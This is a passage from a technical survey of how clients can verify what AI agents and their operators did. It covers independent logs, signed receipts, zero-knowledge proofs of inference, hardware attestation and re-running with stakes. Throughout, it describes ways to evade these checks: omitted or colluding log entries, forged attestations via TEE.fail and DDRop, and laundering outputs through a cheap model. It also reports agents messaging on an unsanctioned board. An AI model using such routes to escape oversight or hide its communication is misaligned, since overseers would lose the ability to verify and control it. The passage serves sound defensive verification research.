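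Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns this reasoning into a proof. An auditor may call a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable, and the auditor's method is sound if it never wrongly returns "supported" or "contradicted". If the operator could always have committed one more violation without changing any record that an independent party wrote, a sound method can never return "supported". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the operator's own entries don't change this, because the unrecorded violation was never among those entries.

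Disproving a claim takes less evidence than proving one. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. The mail gateway, which the agent does not control, recorded one such email, and a complete log of authorisations contains no approval for it. That email refutes the claim even if other records are missing. In another example, the agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the gateway recorded four. The auditor cannot yet blame the agent for the fourth, since a person may have used the same account, but now knows to investigate it.

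Few agents have a second record of this kind. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness, the program that drives the agent, wrote the record. When AI models and a panel of people read such records, some could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but even the best noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. Zhao cites a further result from the same research, in which a hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log outside the harness caught all 28.

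Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody is logging. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes how supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

An operator can also exploit the way a Merkle proof hides the other receipts in the tree. The hired agent could put two findings into Tuesday's tree, "none" and "flaw found", and later produce whichever turned out to be right. Both would have valid proofs and the same date.

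### A second signature and a sequence number

Figuera's remedy is to have the service that receives an agent's request write the receipt. The service signs what it observed, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. This takes the service about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time. In the library case, the vulnerability database would sign a receipt for the search agent's query, and the search agent could not alter it. The client would still have to persuade the search agent's owner to disclose the receipt.

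Figuera acknowledges gaps in the scheme. An agent that contacts no service leaves no receipts, so its owner cannot tell whether it was idle or active elsewhere. The company that runs the public log could withhold ten of twenty receipts and still provide a valid proof of inclusion for each one it returns. An owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log or using several independent logs. Services also have little reason to issue receipts, and by Figuera's account none did so in 2026.

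If both parties sign each receipt and keep a copy, neither can later alter it alone. The client can still miss a receipt if it sees only one party's copies, but sequence numbers help it detect omissions. If the search agent numbers the results it delivers for this job and the hired agent shows the client only results 1 and 3, the client knows that result 2 is missing. Withholding the last result leaves no gap, so the client also needs the total from the search agent. Numbers assigned by the hired agent would be of little use, since it could leave out a result before numbering the rest.

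*HANSARD* (2026) assigns this task to separate recorders. They monitor model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegations, and keep a counter for each channel so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap. Activity on channels they do not monitor goes unrecorded.

Two colluding parties can defeat both measures. The hired agent and the search agent can agree not to write a receipt for the search that found the flaw, and to number the remaining results without a gap. They can also both sign a receipt for a search that never took place. Every signature is genuine and the two copies match. A single operator may be able to do this alone, since it can create as many identifiers as it likes.

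Figuera suggests looking for corroboration from other services. A real search of the database should also have left a receipt there, so a search that only the two agents vouch for is suspicious. This makes fraud harder, but the other service might collude too.

A stricter approach is to prevent any designated action from taking effect before its log entry exists, which *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* describes as making the log complete "by construction". For instance, a mail gateway could hold the only password to the mail server and log each message before sending it. The log would cover all mail sent through that server, but not messages the agent sent by another route. The client would also have to trust the gateway or obtain proof of which program it runs.

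### False entries and untrustworthy models

A complete log can still preserve false statements, such as "searched, nothing found" from a search agent that never searched. The hired agent's signature on the same receipt shows only that it received the statement. A receipt from the database would show whether a query arrived, but the database might lack an entry for the flaw, in which case the report would be wrong even though every record was accurate.

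Records of a model's origin have a similar weakness. A developer could log on a ledger which data it used to train a model, and buyers might take this as a reason to trust the model. Allen and colleagues give three reasons why they should not:

- A record of the training data is not proof that the developer used that data and no other.
- Even exact knowledge of the data does not determine how the model will behave, because the training procedure and the computing environment also affect it.
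- Even someone who knew the whole procedure could not normally verify that it produced this model, because training usually involves randomness and a second run gives different weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

They add that even with access to the weights, there is no generally effective way to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model and can trigger later.

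The objection about randomness is probably the easiest to overcome. Developers can make some training runs repeatable by fixing the random choices and the order of the arithmetic, though this has drawbacks. But a successful repetition would confirm only how the model was made, so a buyer would still have to test it to learn how it behaves.

The records still have uses, some of which the survey itself mentions. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can publish a hash of the weights on a ledger so that users can check that their copy is unmodified. Records also help after something has gone wrong. If investigators discover that someone planted false entries in a vulnerability database in March, receipts with the right fields can identify the reports that relied on that database.

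Bindschaedler and his co-authors tested how easily investigators could find such evidence. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search for checks by safety rules returned 79 log entries, of which one was relevant. A query on the structured fields returned only that entry. The improvement came from how the receipts organise information, not from the hashes or the ledger. The researchers designed both the incident and the queries themselves.

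For auditors, the choice of records matters as much as their integrity. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events but, as Zhao notes, does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Zhao recommends that the parties agree on four things before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "We search thoroughly" is too vague to check this way, but "On Tuesday we queried this database about version 4.2 and passed on its full answer" can be checked if the database keeps its own record of queries and answers. If it doesn't, the auditor should call the claim undecidable and name the missing record, so that the client can require it in the next contract.

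## Zero-knowledge proofs that a given model produced an output

A receipt can record that a particular model wrote "none", but the client has only the hired agent's word that this model ran. The operator may have used a smaller one to save money. A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model on an input) can show that the named model produced the output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model's weights or running the model. Producing the proof takes far longer than producing the answer, though proving times have fallen sharply since 2024.

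### From commitment to proof

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement. In the library case, the hired agent's operator would be the provider of the model:

1. *Commit.* The provider publishes the model's architecture *A* (the number and size of its layers and how they connect) and a commitment Com(*W*) to its weights *W*. The weights stay secret.
2. *Ask.* The client sends a prompt *x*.
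3. *Answer.* The provider runs the model and returns an output *y*. If the model picks its words partly at random, a published seed fixes the random choices.
4. *Prove.* From the weights and the intermediate results, the provider computes a proof π. It can do this later, for instance only when the client selects the answer for an audit.
5. *Verify.* Anyone with *A*, *x*, *y*, Com(*W*) and π runs a test that accepts or rejects.

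The test should accept exactly when this statement is true:

*There are weights W that match Com(W), and the architecture A with weights W turns x into y.*

A proof system is sound if a provider with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of passing the test when the statement is false. Commitments call for a slightly stronger property called knowledge soundness, which means that a provider that passes the test must know weights that match the commitment and produce the output. Other weights that match the same commitment exist in principle, and some of them might give whatever answer the provider wants, but nobody can find them, so knowledge soundness is enough.

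The system is zero-knowledge if the proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the statement is true. Formally, a simulator, which is a program without access to the weights, must be able to produce proofs that nobody can distinguish from real ones. A client therefore learns nothing from a real proof that it could not have learned from a simulated one. The simulator can produce these proofs because it sets the verifier's random challenges in advance, which a real provider cannot do.

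### Checking a sum without adding it up

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a sum of products. Most provers for large models therefore use the sumcheck protocol, which checks a sum of 2^*n* terms in *n* short rounds.

Suppose the provider has committed to the four terms 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims they add up to 17. The polynomial *h*(*a*, *b*) = 3 − *a* + 2*b* + 3*ab* gives these terms at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

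1. The provider adds up *h* over both values of *b* and sends the result, *q*₁(*a*) = 8 + *a*. The verifier checks that *q*₁(0) + *q*₁(1) = 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and computes *q*₁(10) = 18. The provider now has to show that *h*(10, 0) + *h*(10, 1) = 18.
3. The provider sends *q*₂(*b*) = *h*(10, *b*) = −7 + 32*b*. The verifier checks that −7 + 25 = 18, picks another random number, say 4, and computes *q*₂(4) = 121.
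4. The provider opens its commitment at the single point (10, 4), and the verifier checks that *h*(10, 4) = 121.

A provider that claimed 18 instead of 17 would have to send a different line in step 1, such as 8 + 2*a*. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line gives the correct value for at most one choice of the random number. For any other choice, the provider must defend a new false claim in the next round, and the opening at the end exposes it. In practice the verifier picks from an enormous range, about 2^124 values in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026).

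To cover a whole neural network, the provider starts from the output and reduces a claim about each layer to a claim about the layer before it, until the only claims left are about the prompt and the committed weights. Because the provider derives the "random" numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far (the Fiat–Shamir transform), it can write the entire proof alone, and a third party can check it years later.

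### Why neural networks are expensive to prove

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, typically the whole numbers modulo a prime *p*. AI chips are fast because their matrix units multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that multiplying two numbers of that size takes several smaller multiplications, and that provers did not use the matrix units until very recently.

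Models also normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds them. The same model can therefore give slightly different results on two machines, and a single changed word affects every word after it. Provers convert the model to fixed-point numbers by multiplying each value by a constant and rounding the result. With a constant of 256, a weight of 0.37 becomes 95. The proof covers this converted model, which does not always give the same answers as the original.

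Arithmetic in a finite field can also wrap around. For example, 60 + 60 equals 19 modulo 101. A cheating provider could therefore pass off a wrong sum as correct unless the proof also shows that every number stayed in range. Solberg's prime is about 2^31, and a single sum in a large model can reach 2^29.

Functions such as exponentials are awkward to build from additions and multiplications, so provers put all permitted pairs of input and output in a table and prove that every pair in the computation appears there. Solberg counts about 700 billion of these lookups for running a 32-billion-parameter model over 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words).

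The proof must also account for every intermediate value, which takes a lot of memory. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an earlier system, zkGPT, was tested on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, peak memory rose from 240 GB for 64 tokens to 532 GB for 256.

### Proving times from 2024 to late 2026

In 2024 the system zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on a single A100 graphics processor (GPU), producing a proof of under 200 kB. Later measurements of zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model vary widely. Xia and colleagues report 34 to 48 seconds, excluding one-off setup, while *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds. Proving times from different papers are therefore only a rough guide. The 2026 paper also proposes a far faster protocol,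 which commits to all intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and opens only a few of them. However, it replaces the cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how separable the internal values of different models are.

The table shows results reported in 2026. Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT. Solberg built Sable and also describes FlashProve, a system from the AI developer Anthropic. FlashProve-Next comes from an independent researcher, Song (2026), whose paper of the same name also gives the comparison with ordinary running time for FlashProve.

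| System | Model and length | Hardware | Proving time | Multiple of ordinary running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192 CPU cores | 148 s | about 1,560 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU | about 9 s on average, in batches of 24 | 71–93 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 41–50 |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, one reply | One RTX 6000D GPU | 570 s | about 103 |

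The running times in the last column can't be used to rank the systems, because they come from different software and hardware and the systems prove different things.

zkComposer, from July 2026, gains speed by using more hardware and, according to Sanjaya and colleagues, keeps the full guarantee. It divides the model into groups of layers and proves the groups in parallel. Neighbouring proofs share a commitment to the values that pass between them, so a provider cannot end one group with one set of values and begin the next with another. Splitting the input as well makes it up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT on GPT-2. If that factor applied to the run in the table, the proof would take about 22 seconds, still more than 200 times as long as the answer.

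Proving remained slow on ordinary processors, even for small models. In September 2026, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* reported that another prover, DeepProve, took 104 to 526 seconds, depending on the size of the GPT-2 model, with 32 processor threads and only 16 tokens of text.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), published the same month, assesses the readiness of twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use, and finds none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. It uses the category "requires R&D" for techniques that have a research foundation but lack key components, and are roughly five to ten years from use. Full proofs for the largest commercial models fitted that description in September. Song describes a system from that month that took 1,259 seconds to prove 5 of the 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter model, and its proofs were not zero-knowledge.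 If the provider had falsified one block at random, such a proof would have missed it about 97% of the time.

FlashProve suggests that five years may be too pessimistic. It proves outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for any one token, and the proof hides the weights. But by default each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given stretch of text. FlashProve does not check random word choices, and the proof still passes if the provider cuts a reply short. It also proves an integer version of a compressed release of the model. In two sets of texts, this version's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions.

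Sable covers the whole reply, including random word choices and the rule for when to stop, but it is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose them, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. The proof for 4,096 tokens is large, at 135 MiB, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions, so a client that has tested the original would have to test the integer version separately.

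FlashProve-Next avoids this conversion by proving statements about the floating-point model that the provider runs. It allows for rounding errors within declared limits and hides the weights and any secret instructions. To reduce the work, it checks only a random sample of the computation. The provider commits to a record of the run before someone else reveals the random seed that selects 153 checks, 51 in each of three pools. If half the work in one pool is wrong, all 51 checks miss it with probability 2^−51.

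This guarantee does not cover a provider that falsifies just under half of the work. Extending it to cover falsification of anything above a tenth would take 6.6 times as many checks, with a roughly proportional increase in computation. Song ran the full set of checks only on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Song ran six checks on a 4-billion-parameter model, four of them on the computation, and four random checks would miss a half-falsified computation one time in sixteen. The 1.5 seconds Song reports for a 30-billion-parameter model is the time for a test of one component, and that test does not tie the computation to the model's reply. Parts of the security proof for the fast version are unfinished.

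With a proof costing about 100 times as much as an answer, Song expects providers to prove perhaps 1% of their replies, which would roughly double their computing costs. If an operator saves 2 dollars per report by using a smaller model and clients demand a proof for one report in a hundred, cheating is profitable unless getting caught costs the operator more than 200 dollars.

For the library report, proving every step may already be affordable if the agents use a model with public weights. Suppose the job takes 20 calls to a 32-billion-parameter model, each with 4,096 tokens. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per call, the proofs cost 1.28 dollars, which is within the 3 dollars the client was willing to spend on verification. Generating them takes one GPU about half an hour. The client then downloads 2.8 GB and takes six minutes to check the proofs. Hardware attestation and re-running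 a sample of the work are cheaper still, if the client trusts the chip maker or the other participants.

### What the proven statement leaves out

The proof shows that the weights match a commitment, but it does not show that they are good weights. An operator can produce a valid proof for a model with a backdoor, or for one that its developer trained to give clients good news. The client also needs to know whose commitment it is. If the operator advertises a well-known model, the client has to compare the commitment with one from the model's developer or an auditor, or with one it computes itself if the weights are public.

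In July 2026, Gong and colleagues showed that when a model's weights are private, a valid proof does not guarantee that the provider did as much computation as the declared model size implies. This is a problem for buyers who pay more for a larger model. The result does not cover models whose weights are public or independently certified, and it is not a flaw in the proof systems, whose guarantees never covered the amount of computation.

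The proof does not show that the input *x* is true. When an agent uses tools, *x* includes whatever the tools returned, even a fabricated search result. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from what FlashProve-Next guarantees. A signed receipt from the vulnerability database would partly fill this gap, because the client could check that the database's answer appears in *x* unaltered.

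*x* also includes the operator's instructions to the model. An operator that wrote "if in doubt, answer 'none'" could still supply a valid proof. A client that sees all of *x* can read the instruction, but many operators keep their instructions secret. FlashProve-Next makes operators commit to the secret text, so they cannot change it unnoticed, but the client still cannot read it.

The operator can also choose which run to submit. It could ask the model the same question ten times in different words, get "flaw found" nine times and "none" once, and prove only the run that returned "none". Letting the client choose the seed makes the random choices harder to manipulate, but the operator can still reword the question.

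### A valid proof of a false report

Suppose the proof system is perfect and adds no overhead. The search agent missed the database entry and sent the hired agent the text "nothing found", and from this the hired agent's model output "none". The proof shows that the committed model computed this answer correctly from the input it was given, but the answer is still wrong because version 4.2 has the flaw.

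If the search agent also proves its own run, the client learns that the agent's model did write "nothing found". The agent may still have looked up the wrong version or used an outdated database.

If the input *x* contains the database entry and the output *y* is "none", the client knows that the model had the evidence and that nobody edited its answer afterwards, but cannot tell whether the model overlooked the entry or lied about it.

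A proof is more useful when the client already knows how well the committed model performs. Suppose an auditor has tested the model on many library versions and found that it misses 5% of flaws and reports no false ones. If one version in ten is flawed, then out of 1,000 versions the model answers "none" for 900 sound ones and 5 flawed ones, so about 0.6% of its "none" reports are false. If an agent always answers "none" without checking, 10% of its reports are false.

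The auditor's test is weak evidence about today's report if the hired agent's operator may have changed the model since. The proof rules out such a change, so the client no longer has to spend 200 dollars on test questions to look for one. But the 0.6% rate also depends on the model getting the same kind of input as in the test. If the auditor gave it complete database results but the search agent sends "nothing found" without searching, the true rate could be as high as 10%, and every proof would still pass.

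## Hardware attestation and re-running the work

The fastest zero-knowledge systems take at least 40 times as long to prove a reply as a model takes to write it. The client has two faster ways to check which model wrote "none". The hired agent can run the model on a chip that signs a statement of what it is running, or someone else can run the model again and compare the results. Relying on the chip requires the client to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the machine. Re-running works only if the checkers actually do the work and two honest runs produce matching results.

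### What the chip signs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. By design, the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or change what happens inside. Server chips from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine in this way, and some Nvidia graphics processors have a matching mode for AI models. A client can check from a distance what is running in a TEE, a procedure called remote attestation:

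1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the operator starts a program in the TEE, the chip hashes it. The hash is called the measurement.
3. The client sends a random number, the nonce.
4. The chip returns the signature σ = Sign(H(program), nonce).
5. The client checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expected.

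The nonce stops the operator from sending an old attestation. The measurement is useful only if the client knows which program has that hash, so either the program must be public or an auditor must have examined it.

To cover a particular reply, the program inside the TEE also has to sign its output. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe a system that does this for parties who want a model to answer questions about data they will not show each other. Applied to the library report, each signature would cover a nonce and a hash of four items:

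| Item | In the library report |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions to the model |
| Input | A signed hash of the search and code-analysis results |
| Model | A signed hash of the weights |
| Output | "None" |

The client recomputes the hashes of the items it can see. For a secret system prompt, it needs a commitment that the operator published beforehand.

Using the chip's own key for every signature is slow, so the program can create its own key inside the TEE, have the chip attest that key once, and use it from then on. Duddu and He tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel server with an Nvidia H100. Hashing and signing added 0.02% to 0.18% to the running time with the chip's key and 0.001% to 0.014% with the program's key. Hashing the weights took another 58 to 68 seconds, but only once, at startup. The TEE itself slows a model by less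 than 7%, according to earlier benchmarks they cite.

Attestation takes much longer if the program hashes the weights again each time. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single attested answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 43.3 seconds, against 14.5 seconds without attestation. Hashing took 27 seconds and the chips' signatures less than one. When one attestation covered a chat of 50 questions, the total time rose only from 227 to 256 seconds. The signed record also includes the graphics processor's attestation, because an operator could otherwise attach an unprotected processor.

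The same system can attest a model's test result by signing hashes of the model, the test questions and the score. This would help a client that relies on an auditor's finding that a model misses 5% of flaws. If the attested test result and the attested report contain the same model hash, the score belongs to the model that wrote the report. On a standard multiple-choice exam, attestation took 0.9% to 2.5% of the total time when the questions fitted in protected memory, and 7.7% to 11.2% when they stayed on disk.

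Neither an attestation nor a zero-knowledge proof guarantees that a search result is true. But a TEE can run the agent's whole program, including the code that contacts the vulnerability database, so an attestation could also cover the query about version 4.2 and the answer. If the chip measures only the program the agent started with, the attestation would not cover a tool the agent adds later. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) therefore proposes putting a hash of the agent's tool list in its certificate and refusing the agent access as soon as its current list no longer matches the hash.

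### Attacks on trusted hardware

Anyone who extracts a chip's attestation key can sign false statements about which program is running and on which machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October on an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers used a device costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines. With those keys, an attacker could also pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI models without any protection.

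*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and another attack from 2025, Battering RAM, to a common cause. When the chips encrypt memory, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and an observer can exploit the repetition. Fixing this requires changing the hardware.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described another attack in September 2026, using a small circuit board that makes writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads old data as if it were current, because the encryption keeps memory secret but does not check that it is up to date. The researchers could forge attestations on Intel's system. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the board costs less than 200 dollars, and the attack requires control of the server's software and brief physical access.

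Intel and AMD replied that DDRop falls outside their threat models because it needs physical access. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail either. That position is defensible for a business that rents servers in a guarded building, but it does not help the client in a decentralised network, where the operator who would profit from a forged attestation often owns the machine and can open it.

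Attacking the hardware can be profitable. Skipping the search saves the hired agent 4 dollars per report. If its attestations are the only check on the search, a 200-dollar device pays for itself after 50 reports and a 1,000-dollar device after 250, leaving aside the attacker's time and skill. An operator who saves only 2 cents per job would need 10,000 or 50,000 jobs to recover the cost, which is still not many for an automated service.

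*Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral third party host the hardware, and considers cloud companies natural candidates because they guard their data centres and often keep the locations secret. But an attestation identifies the software, not where it runs. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that connects clients to TEEs. An attacker could divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised machine, and none of the seven methods tested for tying the attestation to the connection prevented this. A client that wants a guarded machine therefore needs the cloud company to confirm separately that the machine is one of its own.

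The cloud company can also be the attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack from April 2026 in which a malicious host interferes with an AMD processor as it starts up. The host can then read protected memory and forge attestations without touching the hardware. AMD acknowledged the flaw and listed firmware updates. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack on AMD's system.

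Even with flawless chips, the manufacturer remains a single point of trust. Allen and colleagues point out that the design does not prevent a manufacturer and a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake TEE. The two might not be able to read what was already running in genuine TEEs, but they could add the fake one to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing.

A client buying a 10-dollar report can reasonably disregard the spy agency, but it should care a good deal about who hosts the machine. An attestation from a neutral company's patched server is strong evidence of which program ran, while one from a server in the operator's own building is now little better than the operator's signature. A network that requires neutral hosts gets better evidence but depends on a handful of cloud companies, and its members may have joined to avoid that dependence.

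### Checking a sample of jobs

Re-running the work requires no special hardware. A validator runs the same model on the same input and compares the results. Re-running every job would roughly double the computation, so a network can check jobs at random and require operators to lock up a stake that they lose if a check fails.

Let *g* be the amount an operator saves by cheating on one job, *p* the probability that a validator checks the job, *d* the probability that a check detects the cheating, and *S* the stake. Each cheated job brings in *g* and costs the operator *p* × *d* × *S* on average. Cheating therefore loses money if

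*p* × *d* × *S* > *g*.

Suppose an operator saves 2 cents per job by using a smaller model, has staked 10 dollars, and would fail 95% of checks. To make cheating unprofitable, the share of jobs re-run, *p*, has to exceed 0.02 / (0.95 × 10) = 0.0021, or about one job in 475. At that rate, an operator that cheats every time gets caught after 500 jobs on average, by which point it has saved 10 dollars, the same amount as the stake it loses. If a re-run costs 4 cents, the checks add less than a hundredth of a cent to the price of a job.

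This is the earlier condition for blame to deter, *q* × *L* > *s*, with two improvements. The chance of detection no longer depends on whether a client discovers the flaw, and an operator cannot escape the loss by abandoning its identity, because the network already holds the money.

The formula relies on several assumptions that a careless design can break:

- *The operator cannot predict the checks.* The network has to choose which jobs to check after the operator has committed to its results. Otherwise the operator will be honest only on those jobs.
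- *The stake covers everything still unchecked.* If an operator cheats on 10,000 jobs before the first check comes back, it saves 200 dollars and loses 10.
- *Honest operators rarely fail.* If honest work fails a check with probability *f*, the condition becomes *p* × (*d* − *f*) × *S* > *g*. With *f* at 1%, the network has to check one job in 470, and honest operators lose about a fiftieth of a cent per job to false alarms.
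- *The validator compares enough of the work.* An agent that always answers "none" will match an honest re-run for nine library versions in ten. If validators compare only the final answer, *d* is at most 10%. Since skipping the search saves 4 dollars, the stake would have to exceed 40 dollars even if validators checked every report. They need to compare the database results and the model's intermediate output as well.

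Passed checks also give a client limited evidence about an operator's other jobs. Zhou derives the bound ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of replay checks passed, ε limits how far the operator may deviate from the declared model, and α is the accepted risk of being wrong. If ε is read as the share of jobs that would have failed a check, and α is 5%, an operator that has passed 20 checks could still be deviating on up to 14% of its jobs. After 100 checks, the limit is 3%.

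Validators also need the model and the data. Song notes that random-sampling schemes depend on staked validators who hold the model, which rules out models with secret weights. Validators must receive the client's question too, whereas a TEE can keep it private.

### Results that stand unless someone objects

In an optimistic scheme, the operator posts a hash of its result together with a stake. Nobody is required to check the result, which stands unless someone challenges it within a set period, such as a day. Xia and colleagues list the resulting fraud proofs, along with zero-knowledge proofs and hardware attestations, as ways to verify an agent's transactions.

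When a challenger reports a different result, running the model in the smart contract would cost too much, so the two parties narrow the dispute down:

1. Each posts a hash of the state of its computation at the halfway point.
2. If the hashes match, the disagreement must lie in the second half. If they differ, it began in the first half.
3. The parties repeat this within the disputed half until a single step remains. A computation of a million steps takes 20 rounds.
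4. The contract, or a referee, carries out that one step, and whoever had it wrong loses their stake.

One honest challenger is enough, however many participants are dishonest. But that challenger must have the model and the input, re-run the job, and record its objection on the ledger before the challenge period ends. If only the hired agent has the search results, outsiders cannot challenge its report.

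Because of the delay, the client must either wait a day before installing version 4.2 or install it immediately and risk learning the next day that the report was false. Slashing the hired agent's stake might pay for some of the damage, but it will not remove the flawed library from the company's systems.

### Why checkers stop checking

Both arrangements assume that someone does the checking, and success undermines the incentive to do it. Let *k* be the cost of a check, *R* the reward for exposing a cheat, and *c* the share of jobs on which operators cheat. Checking pays only if

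*c* × *d* × *R* > *k*.

If every operator is honest, *c* is zero and validators lose money on each job they re-run. A validator that approves all jobs without re-running any earns as much as a careful one and spends less. Once enough validators do this, the true check rate falls below one in 475 and cheating becomes profitable again.

If each check costs 4 cents, the reward is 5 dollars (half the stake) and *d* is 95%, checkers break even when operators cheat on 0.84% of jobs, or one in 119. Cheating should therefore settle near that rate instead of disappearing. Doubling the reward to the full 10 dollars would halve that rate, but an operator that expects to be caught could then report itself under a second identity and recover its whole stake. To prevent this, the network has to keep or destroy part of any stake it takes.

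Paying validators for every check, whatever the outcome, means their income no longer depends on catching cheats, but it also makes skipping checks more tempting. The network can counter this by planting results it knows to be wrong and penalising validators that approve them. If one job in a hundred is a plant, a validator that skips a check saves 4 cents but has a 1% chance of approving a planted result, so a penalty of more than 4 dollars for each missed plant makes skipping unprofitable. This works only if validators cannot tell the plants from ordinary jobs.

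A validator might also copy another validator's verdict instead of checking the work itself. Validators can prevent this by each publishing a commitment to their verdict before any of them reveals one. This does not help if one operator controls several validators, because the operator can check the work once and submit the same verdict from all of them.

### Why two honest runs can differ

A validator that runs the right model on the right input may still get a different answer, because floating-point rounding depends on the order of additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

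A graphics processor divides long sums among thousands of small units. The order in which it combines the parts can vary with the type of chip, the software version and even the number of other requests it is handling, and a different order can slightly change the result. When two candidates for the next word are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model writes and how the text continues. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers in 15,120 pairings and found a 5.8-fold spread in how reproducible their output was.

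One remedy is to accept small differences. In TOPLOC, the operator stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values with each reply. A validator feeds the reply through its own copy of the model, which takes less time than generating the text word by word, and accepts it if the internal values are close enough to those in the fingerprint. Song considers such fingerprints effective when the validator has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, but points out that clients of closed models never do.

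Honest operators can lose their stakes if the threshold is too tight, while a threshold that is too loose lets some cheating pass. Song's measurements for FlashProve-Next give some idea of the trade-off, although that system sets a rounding limit for each operation instead of using TOPLOC's fingerprints. On five models, the limits wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and none of 1.96 million rows of other operations. When Song reduced the precision of all matrix multiplications, blocks accounting for 68% of the computation exceeded the limits.

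A provider could cheat more subtly and stay within these limits by ignoring the parts of a text that least influence the next word, because this changes the output no more than ordinary rounding does. It could save 12% to 15% of the computation at about 4,000 tokens and 34% to 55% at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. These figures are upper bounds because the test assumed perfect knowledge of which parts to ignore.

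Fingerprints also leave a loophole that Song calls laundering. An operator can have a cheap model write the reply, then run the text through the expensive model once to collect genuine internal values. To catch this, the validator has to check that the expensive model, with the agreed random seed, would have produced those words.

Verde instead makes honest runs identical. It replaces the usual routines for graphics processors with reproducible operators, which add numbers in the same order on every chip. Validators can then compare plain hashes, and any mismatch means somebody used the wrong model or input or made an error. Identical runs also make it possible to narrow a dispute to one step, because two honest parties would otherwise appear to disagree at the first rounding difference.

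| | Tolerance threshold (TOPLOC) | Reproducible operators (Verde) |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest runs | Close | Identical |
| Burden on the operator | Storing a fingerprint | Slower arithmetic in a fixed order |
| Validator's work | One pass over the finished text | A full re-run |
| Main weakness | Cheats smaller than the threshold | Everyone must use the same routines, and at least one party that runs the job must be honest |

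A threshold suits frequent checks that don't take much compute and in which an occasional false alarm does little harm. When a single mismatch can cost an operator its whole stake, bit-for-bit agreement is worth some loss of speed.

### One agent that nobody can replay

The library report depends on several agents, and a validator may be able to re-run only some of them. Zhou's "Chain Verifiability Theorem" holds that one unverifiable agent inside a chain breaks end-to-end verification for every agent after it. Zhou concludes that agents in the middle of a chain should use the most reproducible models.

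Suppose the hired agent and the code-analysis agent use public models with reproducible operators, while the search agent uses a closed model that gives a different answer each time. A validator re-runs the hired agent on the recorded inputs, including the search agent's message "nothing found", and gets "none" again, so the check passes. But the validator cannot confirm that an honest search would have produced "nothing found", so the client knows only that "none" follows from a message nobody can verify. The validator can still check the code analysis, because it does not depend on the search, but the analysis may not reveal the flaw if the source code resembles none of the known patterns.

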